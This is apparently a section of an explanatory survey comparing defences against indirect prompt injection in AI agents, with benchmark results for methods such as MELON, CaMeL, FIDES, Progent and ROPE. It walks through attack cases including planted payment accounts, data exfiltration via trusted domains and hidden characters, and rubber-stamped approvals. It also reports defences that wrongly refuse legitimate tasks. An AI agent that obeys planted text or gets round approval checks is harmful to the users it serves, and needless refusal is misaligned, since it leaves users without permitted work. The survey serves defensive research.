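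AttriGuard keeps the user's request as it is and has a model rewrite the outside text so that it still contains the facts but has less power to direct the agent. The model turns computer-readable structures into sentences, and "you should send the report" into a statement that the text says someone should send it. The agent still works from the original text, but the harness blocks any call it proposes that does not reappear when it reads the rewritten version. The agent doesn't work from the rewritten text because rewriting loses details. In *AttriGuard*'s tests with GPT-4.1-mini, doing so cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 70.6% to 61.8%.

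*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varies both the request and the material. Each time a tool returns a result, the harness saves the agent's state and reruns the next step with the real request or a neutral probe, and with the original material or a cleaned copy. None of these trial runs can take real actions. If removing only the suspicious passages makes the proposed action disappear, AgentSentry deletes them and lets the agent choose again. It also tracks changes over several tool results to catch attacks that take effect gradually.

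The researchers compared all three methods on AgentDojo. These are their results for GPT-4o, averaged over three kinds of attack:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks with a false alarm | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 78.4% | 26.2% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 65.0% | 41.2% | 9.8% |
| MELON | 23.7% | 56.7% | 1.0% |
| AttriGuard | 25.8% | 73.2% | 4.2% |
| AgentSentry | 2.1% | 76.3% | 0.0% |

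AttriGuard and MELON raise false alarms about equally often, but AttriGuard causes far fewer tasks to fail because it rejects a single call and lets the agent continue. The AgentSentry paper tested this directly with another model, Qwen3-Max. When AgentSentry stopped the task at an alarm instead of cleaning the text, the share of users' tasks completed under attack fell from 92.3% to 55.4%.

The table comes from the developers of the winning method, and their rivals report better figures for their own methods. Zhu and colleagues measured false alarms in 9.3% of tasks for MELON, and *AttriGuard* reports that no fixed attacks succeeded, after excluding cases it treats as out of scope. AgentSentry's zero also did not hold in a separate test of delayed attacks and attacks spread over several sources, where 11 of 96 succeeded.

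*Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) raises the more basic objection that causal checks can make legitimate tool use look like an attack. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the list is supposed to determine what the agent does. All nine of MELON's false alarms in its developers' own test came from requests like this. Zhu and colleagues argue that such requests are real security risks, since anyone who can edit the list controls the agent. That is true, but the agent would still refuse work at a company whose staff use shared task lists.

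### Reading the model's hidden states

A model's internal activity can reveal a planted instruction even when the model then obeys it. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal states of eight openly available models just before each reply. They trained a probe, a weighted sum of those values, to tell whether the latest tool result contained an attack.

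The researchers tested the probes on workplaces, attacks and system prompts absent from the training data. The probes scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random contaminated case above a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers picked each model's best layer using the same test data. A probe trained only on English also scored 0.94 on a Chinese version of the tests.

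AUROC does not measure how many alarms would be false where attacks are rare. About a quarter of the strict test cases for one model were contaminated, a far higher share than in an ordinary mailbox. But an alarm here causes little disruption. The harness starts the model's reasoning with a short reminder about planted instructions, then repeats it for the next three turns. On difficult AgentDojo cases, this cut attack success from 34.6% to 0.0% for Qwen3.5-27B, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 92.4% to 89.7%. Giving the reminder at every turn, without a probe, lowered task completion to 82.4%.

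Companies that use closed models cannot see these internal states, but they might be able to run a small open model alongside and probe that instead. A probe on Qwen3-8B worked about as well on transcripts from other models as those models' own probes did.

### What each method assumes about its input

These assumptions limit where a developer can reuse a method. *AttriGuard* reports the times below, which are averages per AgentDojo task with Gemini 2.5 Flash under attack. The undefended agent took 11.5 seconds.

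| Method | Input for which it works | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Text from a single untrusted source, which stays readable when marked; datamarking may not suit code | 12.6 s |
| Prompt Guard | Plain text, with attacks in familiar wording | 10.1 s |
| PromptArmor | Plain text from which a program can cut the planted passage | 21.1 s |
| Tool-result parsing | Results with fields in a known format | Not reported |
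| MELON | Material that the user has not asked the agent to obey | 16.6 s |
| AttriGuard | Text that a model can rewrite without losing the facts | 32.4 s |
| AgentSentry | Material that the harness can separate from the user's request and replay | 38.0 s, against 17.1 s undefended (Qwen3-Max, no attack) |
| Hidden-state probe | Text read by a model whose internal states are accessible | Not reported |

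Prompt Guard appears faster than no defence because it removes text that the agent would otherwise process. All the methods were developed for text, so a developer whose agent works from screenshots would have to extract the words first or build a different filter.

MELON and AttriGuard examine only tool calls, so they do not protect a summariser. Of 66 attacks that MELON missed, 73% achieved their goal through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. AgentSentry also compares written replies when the agent proposes no tool call. But its evaluation counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out an unauthorised action, so it does not show whether AgentSentry would protect a summariser.

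False facts are harder to screen out than instructions. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay a doctor, and a planted record lists the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The address has the right format, and the agent calls the tool that the user wanted. Zhang and colleagues adapted attacks to AgentSentry's design. Of the 19 that worked on the undefended agent, two also beat AgentSentry, both by planting a false recipient as an ordinary data field. The new account number in the supplier's email would also pass a format check, and a causal check would show that the clerk had asked the assistant to pay the invoice.

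## The case for enforcing rules outside the model

The clerk's employer could stop the payment to the new bank account without noticing anything odd about the supplier's email. Ordinary software could check the account against the finance department's list and refuse to pay any account not on it, whether or not the email had misled the model.

Researchers who favour enforcing rules outside the model assume that an attacker will eventually fool it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post for developers, offers the rule of thumb that an agent can do by mistake, or at an attacker's request, anything it can do at a user's request. Safety should therefore rest on a component that does not interpret natural language. A reworded attack may get past a classifier, but a check on an account number returns the same result however the email is worded. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction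 for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) argues that a filter that stops 99% of attacks fails by the standards of software security, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

Narisetty and colleagues trace the approach to the reference monitor, an idea from the 1970s. A reference monitor checks every access to a protected resource, cannot be tampered with, and is small enough for people to verify. In an agent, its natural place is between the model and its tools.

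### Two models, only one of which has tools

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the agent's work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text instead. An ordinary program, the controller, passes work between them.

If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it, and the controller stores the text as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, which the controller stores as $VAR2 and shows to the user on the privileged model's instruction. The privileged model directs these steps without receiving the text of the email or the summary. It may receive the quarantined model's output only if the controller can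 verify it, for example when the output is one of a fixed set of categories.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model defeats it. The quarantined model can also produce text that tricks the user into copying private data onto a hostile website.

Another weakness, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025, is that an attacker who cannot change the plan may still be able to change a value it uses, such as the address the agent sends a document to. Their system, CaMeL, addresses this by tracking where each value came from.

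### One request through CaMeL

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send some meeting notes to Bob, whose address is in a contact file. CaMeL's privileged model turns the request into a program, in a restricted form of Python, before any model reads either file:

```
notes = read_file("notes.txt")
contact = read_file("contact.txt")
address = query_quarantined_llm("Find Bob's address", contact)
send_email(recipient=address, body=notes)
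```

A custom interpreter runs the program and records which values each variable derives from. It tags each value with its source and the people who may read it. The developers call these tags capabilities. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. Suppose the policy lets the assistant send email without approval only to addresses the user already trusts.

| Step | File with Bob's real address | File with a planted address |
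|---|---|---|
| The privileged model writes the program | Four lines, as above | The same four lines |
| The quarantined model extracts the address | Bob's address | The attacker's address |
| The interpreter records the source | The contact file, which is untrusted | The contact file, which is untrusted |
| The interpreter checks the recipient | Bob is a trusted contact, so the email goes out | The address is unknown, so the interpreter asks the user |

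The two-model pattern alone would have sent the notes to the attacker. An instruction in the file to delete the mailbox would fail under either design, because the quarantined model has no tools and the program contains no code to delete anything.

CaMeL does not detect that the address was planted. If Bob were a new contact, the interpreter would ask the user about Bob's real address too, and the user would have to tell it from the planted one. People who get many such requests tend to approve them without reading them. The CaMeL paper, as Willison quotes it, concedes this problem and acknowledges that someone has to write and maintain the policies.

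According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. Seven percentage points is a modest loss in exchange for a guarantee, but AgentDojo suits a system that plans in advance. *AgentDyn* reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes.

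### Labels, and the check before each action

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, in which software labels data by source and sensitivity and checks the labels before an action takes effect. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) set out the method formally and used it to build FIDES at Microsoft. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both CaMeL and FIDES as implementations of the two-model pattern.

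Each piece of data carries a label (i, S):

- i is its integrity, either T for trusted or U for untrusted.
- S is the set of people who may read it.

The labels have an order, written ⊑, from less to more restrictive. Untrusted data is more restricted than trusted data, so T ⊑ U. Data with fewer permitted readers is also more restricted, so S₁ ⊑ S₂ when S₂ is a subset of S₁. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive value of each part:

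(i₁, S₁) ⊔ (i₂, S₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, S₁ ∩ S₂)

The combined label i₁ ⊔ i₂ is U if either piece is untrusted. Anything the model writes takes the combined label of everything it has read, because nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced it.

Before a tool call, the software applies one or both of two rules. The integrity rule allows a consequential call only if the choice of tool and all its arguments have the label T. The confidentiality rule allows a call to send data to a group of people R only if R ⊆ S, where S is the set of people allowed to read the data. The confidentiality rule alone limits what a hijacked agent can leak, but it does not stop an attacker from hijacking the agent.

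Microsoft gives an example with no attacker. Priya emails Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not entitled to see the figures, also emails Alex. Alex asks an agent to answer both. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of its replies are those allowed to read both, {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it cannot write to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco in, the permitted readers would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply to him without approval.

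Once the model reads an untrusted email, everything it does afterwards is untrusted too. FIDES therefore hides data from the main model if reading it would raise the label of the conversation. It stores the data in a variable, which the main model can pass to a tool without reading its contents. A policy can then require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message body.

Some tasks require the main model to learn something about the hidden data. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request among three emails, the quarantined model can answer a yes-or-no question about them. FIDES restricts the answer to true or false and records this restriction in the label. The policy can then allow the answer where it would block free text, because one bit is too small to carry an instruction.

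Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, without the restricted answers, which few of its tasks need. These are the shares of ordinary tasks each agent completed:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

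Hiding data recovered some of the lost utility in three of the four workplaces. The exception was travel, where the policy already allowed most of the calls and GPT-4o had trouble using variables correctly. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 used them better and raised FIDES's travel score to 68%.

With the checks on, no attack truly succeeded against FIDES. AgentDojo recorded three successes, but the researchers dismissed them after inspecting them. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding data was not enough by itself. But the fields the researchers labelled as untrusted were exactly the fields that at least one AgentDojo attack uses. A company deploying FIDES would not know in advance which fields attackers will use.

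Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in its Agent Framework. An experimental version in the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI covers some of GitHub's tools. It addresses a known attack in which a stranger posts an issue in a public code repository with instructions for the agent to copy private code into a comment. Once the agent has read the issue and the private code, its context is untrusted and private, and the policy prevents it from posting publicly.

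### Rules for each tool call

CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild the agent. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead puts a checkpoint between an existing agent and its tools. The checkpoint enforces a policy, which is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. For example, one rule might allow Slack messages only if the recipient is Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns the reason to the agent so that the agent can continue another way.

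A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else. It may propose changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

It checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If the solver finds any call that P′ allows and P does not, the change needs approval.

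Suppose Alice asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email she sent herself. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The tasks are to summarise her recent emails and post the summary to her Slack account, which requires more tools, so Progent requests approval. When the agent finds her Slack name, Progent restricts messages to that name without requesting approval. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent can't follow it because no rule allows it to send email. The attacker may also manipulate the model that writes the policies into proposing to allow email, but that change would again need approval.

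With GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little change in the share of tasks completed. The 1.0% figure measures how well the policy-writing model chose its rules, even though that model reads outside text when it proposes changes. It does not measure the solver's protection, because the system approved every policy expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. Without later changes, the first policy cut attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

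The results depend on the model. Narisetty and colleagues ran Progent with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both agent and policy writer, on a sample of AgentDojo tasks. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to Progent did no better. But the share of tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls.

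### Tasks that change as the agent works

AgentDyn tests what happens when an agent cannot plan everything in advance. Its 60 tasks involve shopping, GitHub and daily life. They take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's tasks, and offer the agent about 33 tools instead of 20. In every task, the agent has to revise its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. These are the results for GPT-4o under AgentDojo's standard attack:

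| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter (a model removes unneeded tools at the start) | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT (a plan made in advance, with checks on later changes) | 30.0% | 0.8% |

*AgentDyn* attributes CaMeL's score of zero to its program, which has no step for a login that the user never mentioned. Progent's policy writer made mistakes in choosing among so many tools, and these built up until the policy blocked almost everything useful. Progent did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, completing 25.0% of tasks, but the undefended agent completed 51.7%. Meta SecAlign, the trained Llama model, completed 55.0% but let 9.0% of attacks through, so a company would have to choose between completing more of these tasks and blocking more attacks.

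AgentDyn's scores may understate what these defences can do. CaMeL's developers had already said that it needs hand-written policies, and *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because each workplace would need extensive ones. CaMeL also failed the 18 of 60 user requests that *AutoDojo* classes as fully specified, so missing policies may explain part of its score of zero. AgentDyn also instructs agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything, so its scores do not show how much CaMeL or Progent could do with a user available to approve new steps. But a company that had to write policies for every workplace, or keep someone available to approve each unexpected step, would lose much of the benefit of an agent.

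Two newer designs try to enforce the rules without fixing the agent's plan in advance. They come from researchers who also worked on AgentDyn, so independent tests would be valuable.

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, let the agent call tools in any order but restrict where certain values may come from. Before deployment, they list every argument that could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. For each task, a model that sees only the user's request and other trusted information then chooses a rule for each of these arguments. The rule may accept values from one or more of three sources:

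- the request itself, or the user's own account details;
- content from a sender the user named, if the platform has verified the sender's identity;
- the user's own records, such as past orders.

When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code checks that the value appears as a whole item in an accepted source. If a trusted email mentions "notevil.com", an attacker cannot use that mention to get "evil.com" accepted.

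In one AgentDyn task, the user asks the agent to download a document that Lily has shared by email and send her a summary. DRIFT guessed Lily's address from the request alone, then refused her real address because it did not match. ROPE accepted the real address because the user had named Lily and the address came from her verified email. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, the agent completed 36.7% of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks under ROPE, 18.3% under DRIFT and 46.7% with no defence. ROPE cut attack success from 49.6% to 0.3%. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model than the agent, chose the rules in this test.

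ROPE would refuse the earlier request to send notes to an address in a file. Even if the user named the file, ROPE treats it as a single unit that anyone may have written, unless a verified signature covers it. The user would have to give the address, or name a verified sender whose email contains it.

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on limiting what enters the agent's context. An agent normally keeps every tool result there, so a planted instruction can influence every later step. In four-step AgentDojo tasks, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when they appeared in the first step and 5.9% when they appeared in the third. AgentSys gives each tool call to a separate worker agent, which can start workers of its own. The main agent receives only the fields it requested, after ordinary code has checked their format.

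This isolation alone cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.2%, and further checks on the workers' tool calls and data reduced it to 0.8%. The agent completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.5% without the defence. AgentSys offers less protection than ROPE against a planted account number, because the number would pass the format check.

### What the rules guarantee

Each system guarantees something narrower than "no prompt injection", and only under certain conditions.

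| System | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Outside text cannot add steps to the program, and the interpreter blocks any call that breaks the policy | The policies and the tags are correct |
| FIDES | The agent makes no call that the label policy forbids, and sends no private data directly to people who may not read it | The labels and policies are correct |
| Progent | The set of permitted calls never grows without approval | The first policy is suitable, and the approver refuses harmful changes |
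| ROPE | A value under a source rule always appears in a source that the rule accepts | The platform identifies senders correctly, protects the user's records, and the list of harmful arguments is complete |

False values can still do damage within a permitted plan. If a user asks FIDES to summarise some emails for a manager, one of the emails can make the quarantined model write an empty summary, which the agent then sends. Ma and colleagues note that an attacker may also steer the agent from one accepted value to another, such as the wrong supplier from the user's records. If the clerk has told the agent to use the payment details in the supplier's email, and a thief writes from the supplier's real mailbox, ROPE would accept the thief's account number. A rule that allows payments only to accounts already on file would prevent this theft, but it would also block payments to a supplier who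 really had changed banks.

Misleading text is outside the scope of CaMeL, Progent and ROPE, which control only actions.

Private data can also leak through side channels, where an observer learns something from the agent's behaviour without receiving the data itself. Suppose an agent reads a confidential file and then opens one of two web pages, depending on what the file says. The owner of the pages can see which one was opened and infer something about the file. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which covers direct copying of data but not this kind of inference. To prevent that as well, they would have to forbid almost any action that outsiders can observe once the agent has read something private. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two working side channels in CaMeL itself, one of which uses an error that the attacker provokes.

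Labels can be wrong from the start, for example when a user pastes in a stranger's text. GitHub's tools label everything in a private repository as trusted, so text from a hostile contributor would be labelled as trusted too. Narisetty and colleagues warn that in the released version of FIDES, data counts as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

The hardest tasks are those in which outside text is supposed to determine what the agent does. According to Costa and colleagues, in 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks, the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. FIDES can handle some of these tasks by restricting the possible answers to a short list, though a stranger's email could still put an unwanted meeting in the calendar. This doesn't work when the user asks the agent to do whatever an email says, because there is no short list of possible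 answers. Unless the sender is someone the system can verify and the user has chosen to trust, the software has to refuse the request or ask the user to approve each step.

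## The case for limiting what each agent may do

The clerk's employer could also split the work of reading suppliers' emails and paying suppliers between two agents. One could summarise the mailbox without access to payments, and the other could prepare payments from the finance system without reading email. Instructions planted in an email would then reach only the agent that cannot move money.

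*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose agents, which take on any task with powerful tools, are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models. It recommends building agents for particular jobs and designing them so that untrusted text they have read cannot trigger a harmful action. It also suggests asking a person to confirm sensitive actions when there is time.

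### Four ways to narrow an agent

Two of the paper's six design patterns are the two-model pattern and CaMeL's method of writing a program first. The other four are simpler:

- **Choosing from fixed actions.** The model turns a request into one of a list of prepared actions and never sees what the action returns. A shop's chatbot might link to the customer's last order or open the password settings.
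- **Planning before reading.** The agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside material. If the user wants today's schedule sent to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss's address.
- **Processing each document separately.** A separate copy of the model reads each file and returns only something like a number or a yes or no, which cannot carry an instruction. Ordinary code or another model then combines the answers.
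- **Dropping text from later steps.** The system deletes text once it has served its purpose. If a customer asks for a car quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount, the system turns the request into a database query and deletes the request. The model then writes its reply from the query's results.

An attacker can still do some damage under each pattern:

| Pattern | What an attacker can still do | Example applications in the paper |
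|---|---|---|
| Fixed actions | Trigger the wrong action from the list | Customer-service chatbot, file assistant |
| Planning first | Change what goes into a planned step, such as the text of the email to the boss | Email and calendar assistant, database agent, file assistant |
| Separate processing | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document, such as the score for a CV | CV screening, product recommendations, file assistant |
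| Dropping text | Distort the query or summary that the system makes before deleting the text | Customer-service chatbot, medicine-leaflet chatbot, medical diagnosis chatbot |

The risk from a hostile file depends on how the file assistant, which finds and sorts a user's files, is designed. If it can run any command, a single hostile file could make it run the attacker's code. A fixed list of commands prevents that, but loses most of the benefit of using a language model. With planning first, even if the plan allows only searching for files and moving them, planted text could still make the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. With separate processing, one copy of the model reads each file and answers a question such as whether it concerns tax, so a hostile file can affect only where the assistant puts that file.

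Deleting text can also make an agent less helpful. In the medical chatbot, a model summarises the patient's symptoms before the system deletes the patient's message, and an instruction could survive in the summary. Deleting the summary as well prevents this, but the chatbot cannot then relate the diagnosis to what the patient said. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reason from the designs and do not measure how often attacks succeed or how much each pattern reduces utility.

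### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers whose products do not fit these patterns can still avoid dangerous combinations of powers. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make the agent fetch private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft, but cutting off communication is harder than it sounds, because loading an image or showing the user a link can carry data to an attacker's server.

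Willison directs his warning especially at people who connect their own tools. Vendors usually fix a reported leak by closing the route the data took, but they cannot control which tools a user combines. Lecture slides from UT Austin point out that the task often requires one of the three capabilities. An agent that reviews a stranger's code has to read untrusted text, so the developer should remove its access to secrets or the network.

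Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to harms other than data theft. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta applies the rule to three hypothetical agents, each of which loses something useful:

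| Agent | Properties it keeps | How Meta limits the third | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B: it searches the web and knows the user's details | C: a person confirms every action, and the agent opens only web addresses returned by trusted sources | Book a cheap seat while the user is asleep |
| Research assistant | A and C: it reads pages and fills in forms anywhere | B: its browser has no saved logins, and it gets little private information | Use the user's subscriptions or private files |
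| Internal coding agent | B and C: it changes production systems | A: a filter admits only material from trusted authors | Work directly from a stranger's bug report |

The rule also forbids an email assistant that uses company records to answer new customers overnight, because it would need all three properties with nobody there to approve its replies. Meta accepts that the rule excludes some products people want, such as background processes in which human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. A developer can sometimes get around the limit by changing an agent's powers partway through a session. For example, an agent could browse the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before gaining access to internal systems.

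In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram labelling the combination of A and C as "safe", since an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that do not affect the user's security. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but developers must still decide correctly which systems are sensitive. The rule also permits a summariser that tells the clerk a false approval is real, and Meta says that following the rule is not enough to prevent misinformation in an agent's response.

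### Planning for successful manipulation

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) gives another reason for limits. It reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates a person into giving away information or access. In one example, an email about a company restructuring listed some ordinary tasks and also stated that the reader's assistant was fully authorised to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. In tests, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails. To catch such an attack, a filter would have to recognise a lie, often without the necessary context.

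OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-support worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so its software caps refunds and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI advises developers to give an agent the same controls they would want for a person in that job.

OpenAI looks in its products for a "source", through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Its Safe Url measure protects one kind of sink and is designed to detect when the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. The system then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to try another way. OpenAI uses the same mechanism for navigation in its Atlas browser and for searches in its Deep Research tool. Apps inside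 ChatGPT run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that detects unexpected communications and asks for the user's consent.

OpenAI says its trained model refuses most of the attacks the company knows of, so these limits are a second line of defence. Safe Url addresses leaks but not harmful actions such as paying the wrong account.

Limits on where an agent may send data need maintenance. An O'Reilly article describes ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce that the security company Noma disclosed in September 2025. Text planted in a web enquiry form made the agent send customer data to a domain on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations. Noma's researchers had bought the domain for about five dollars after its registration expired.

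### What people approve

Several of these designs rely on a person to approve risky actions, but the approval prompt may not show what makes an action risky. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. When the agent asks to send that file to the auditor, the tool, recipient and file name all look right. A draft reply can also hide stolen data in invisible characters. Approving a command such as `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code the script contains.

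Better prompts help. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
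| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the further gain from stating the combined effect may be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They may do worse in ordinary work, where attacks are much rarer and people have less reason to be suspicious. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in production show only a raw command on a single line, which is much less than the best prompt showed.

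People also approve out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of habit, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Anthropic also commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

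Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval, and the testers had less to lose than on their own projects. Even so, about five in six approved the dangerous command early on, so asking for approval less often would not be enough.

Warnings have a similar weakness. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with compromised agents. Only 8.6% noticed anything unusual when a single warning appeared at the start, compared with 25.0% when an alert interrupted their work.

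Letting people set rules in advance may not help much either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds. Those who could set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When asked, they approved 133 of the 148 actions that the agent carried out beyond their requests. The study involved no attacker, but participants faced the same kind of decision as they would in an attack.

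Approval may work better when people judge something they understand. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. However, approving a plan does not help with a step the agent discovers later. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend showing clearly whether an action can be undone, and they warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. A useful approval prompt would show the clerk that the new account number came from an email and differs from the one on file, so that the clerk could phone the supplier.

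The usual alternative to human approval is review by another model. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers. After improvements, it still missed 7% of a set of attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had built to defeat it. These figures suggest that a model reviews routine commands better than a hurried person does, but its review does not guarantee that dangerous commands will be blocked. According to the O'Reilly article, a second model has the same weakness as the first. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that they could not see into and had little control over.

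### Do the limits leave a useful agent?

The main objection is that people want general agents. The O'Reilly article gives the example of one person asking a coding agent to summarise a file, write a program, run it and query company data in a single session. Nobody can list those tasks in advance, so fixed permissions would either be very broad or constantly obstruct the user. Limits can also withhold useful information. The safest coding agent that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose never reads outside documentation directly. It sees only a strictly formatted description of the available functions, without the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

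People also turn off limits that slow them down. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and automatic approval contributed to 80 of them.

O'Reilly's reply is to attach permissions to each action instead of to the agent. The agent has no permanent access to anything dangerous. It requests access for one action at a time, and ordinary code checks each request, much as in Progent. In the article's example, the code lets a purchasing agent approve invoices only from registered suppliers, sends invoices above $10,000 to a person and rejects those above $50,000. People therefore have fewer requests to review, and those they see are worth checking.

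The clerk's employer could go further and provide a payment tool that accepts only a supplier's name and an amount, then looks up the account on file. The attacker's email could still make the assistant pay the real supplier too early.

Per-action permissions work less well for agents that write code, because permission to run a program does not control what the program does. The program also needs a sandbox and limits on its network access. Checking each action separately would not catch the auditor's file either, because every step in that example was permitted. The software would have to track where the file's contents came from, as FIDES does with its labels. Some decisions, such as whether an email is a scam, have no amount or recipient that code can check. For these, the O'Reilly article recommends making actions reversible and having a person review the most consequential ones.

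## The case that context decides, not the presence of an instruction

Agents often have to act on what they read. For example, a user who tells an agent to handle a colleague's routine requests wants it to follow instructions in that colleague's emails. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian therefore argue that defences should depend on whether an action is appropriate given who is asking, for what, and on whose authority, rather than on separating instructions from data. An attacker may also give no instructions and instead use a false claim to make the action look appropriate, much as in the social engineering that OpenAI describes.

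### Contextual integrity

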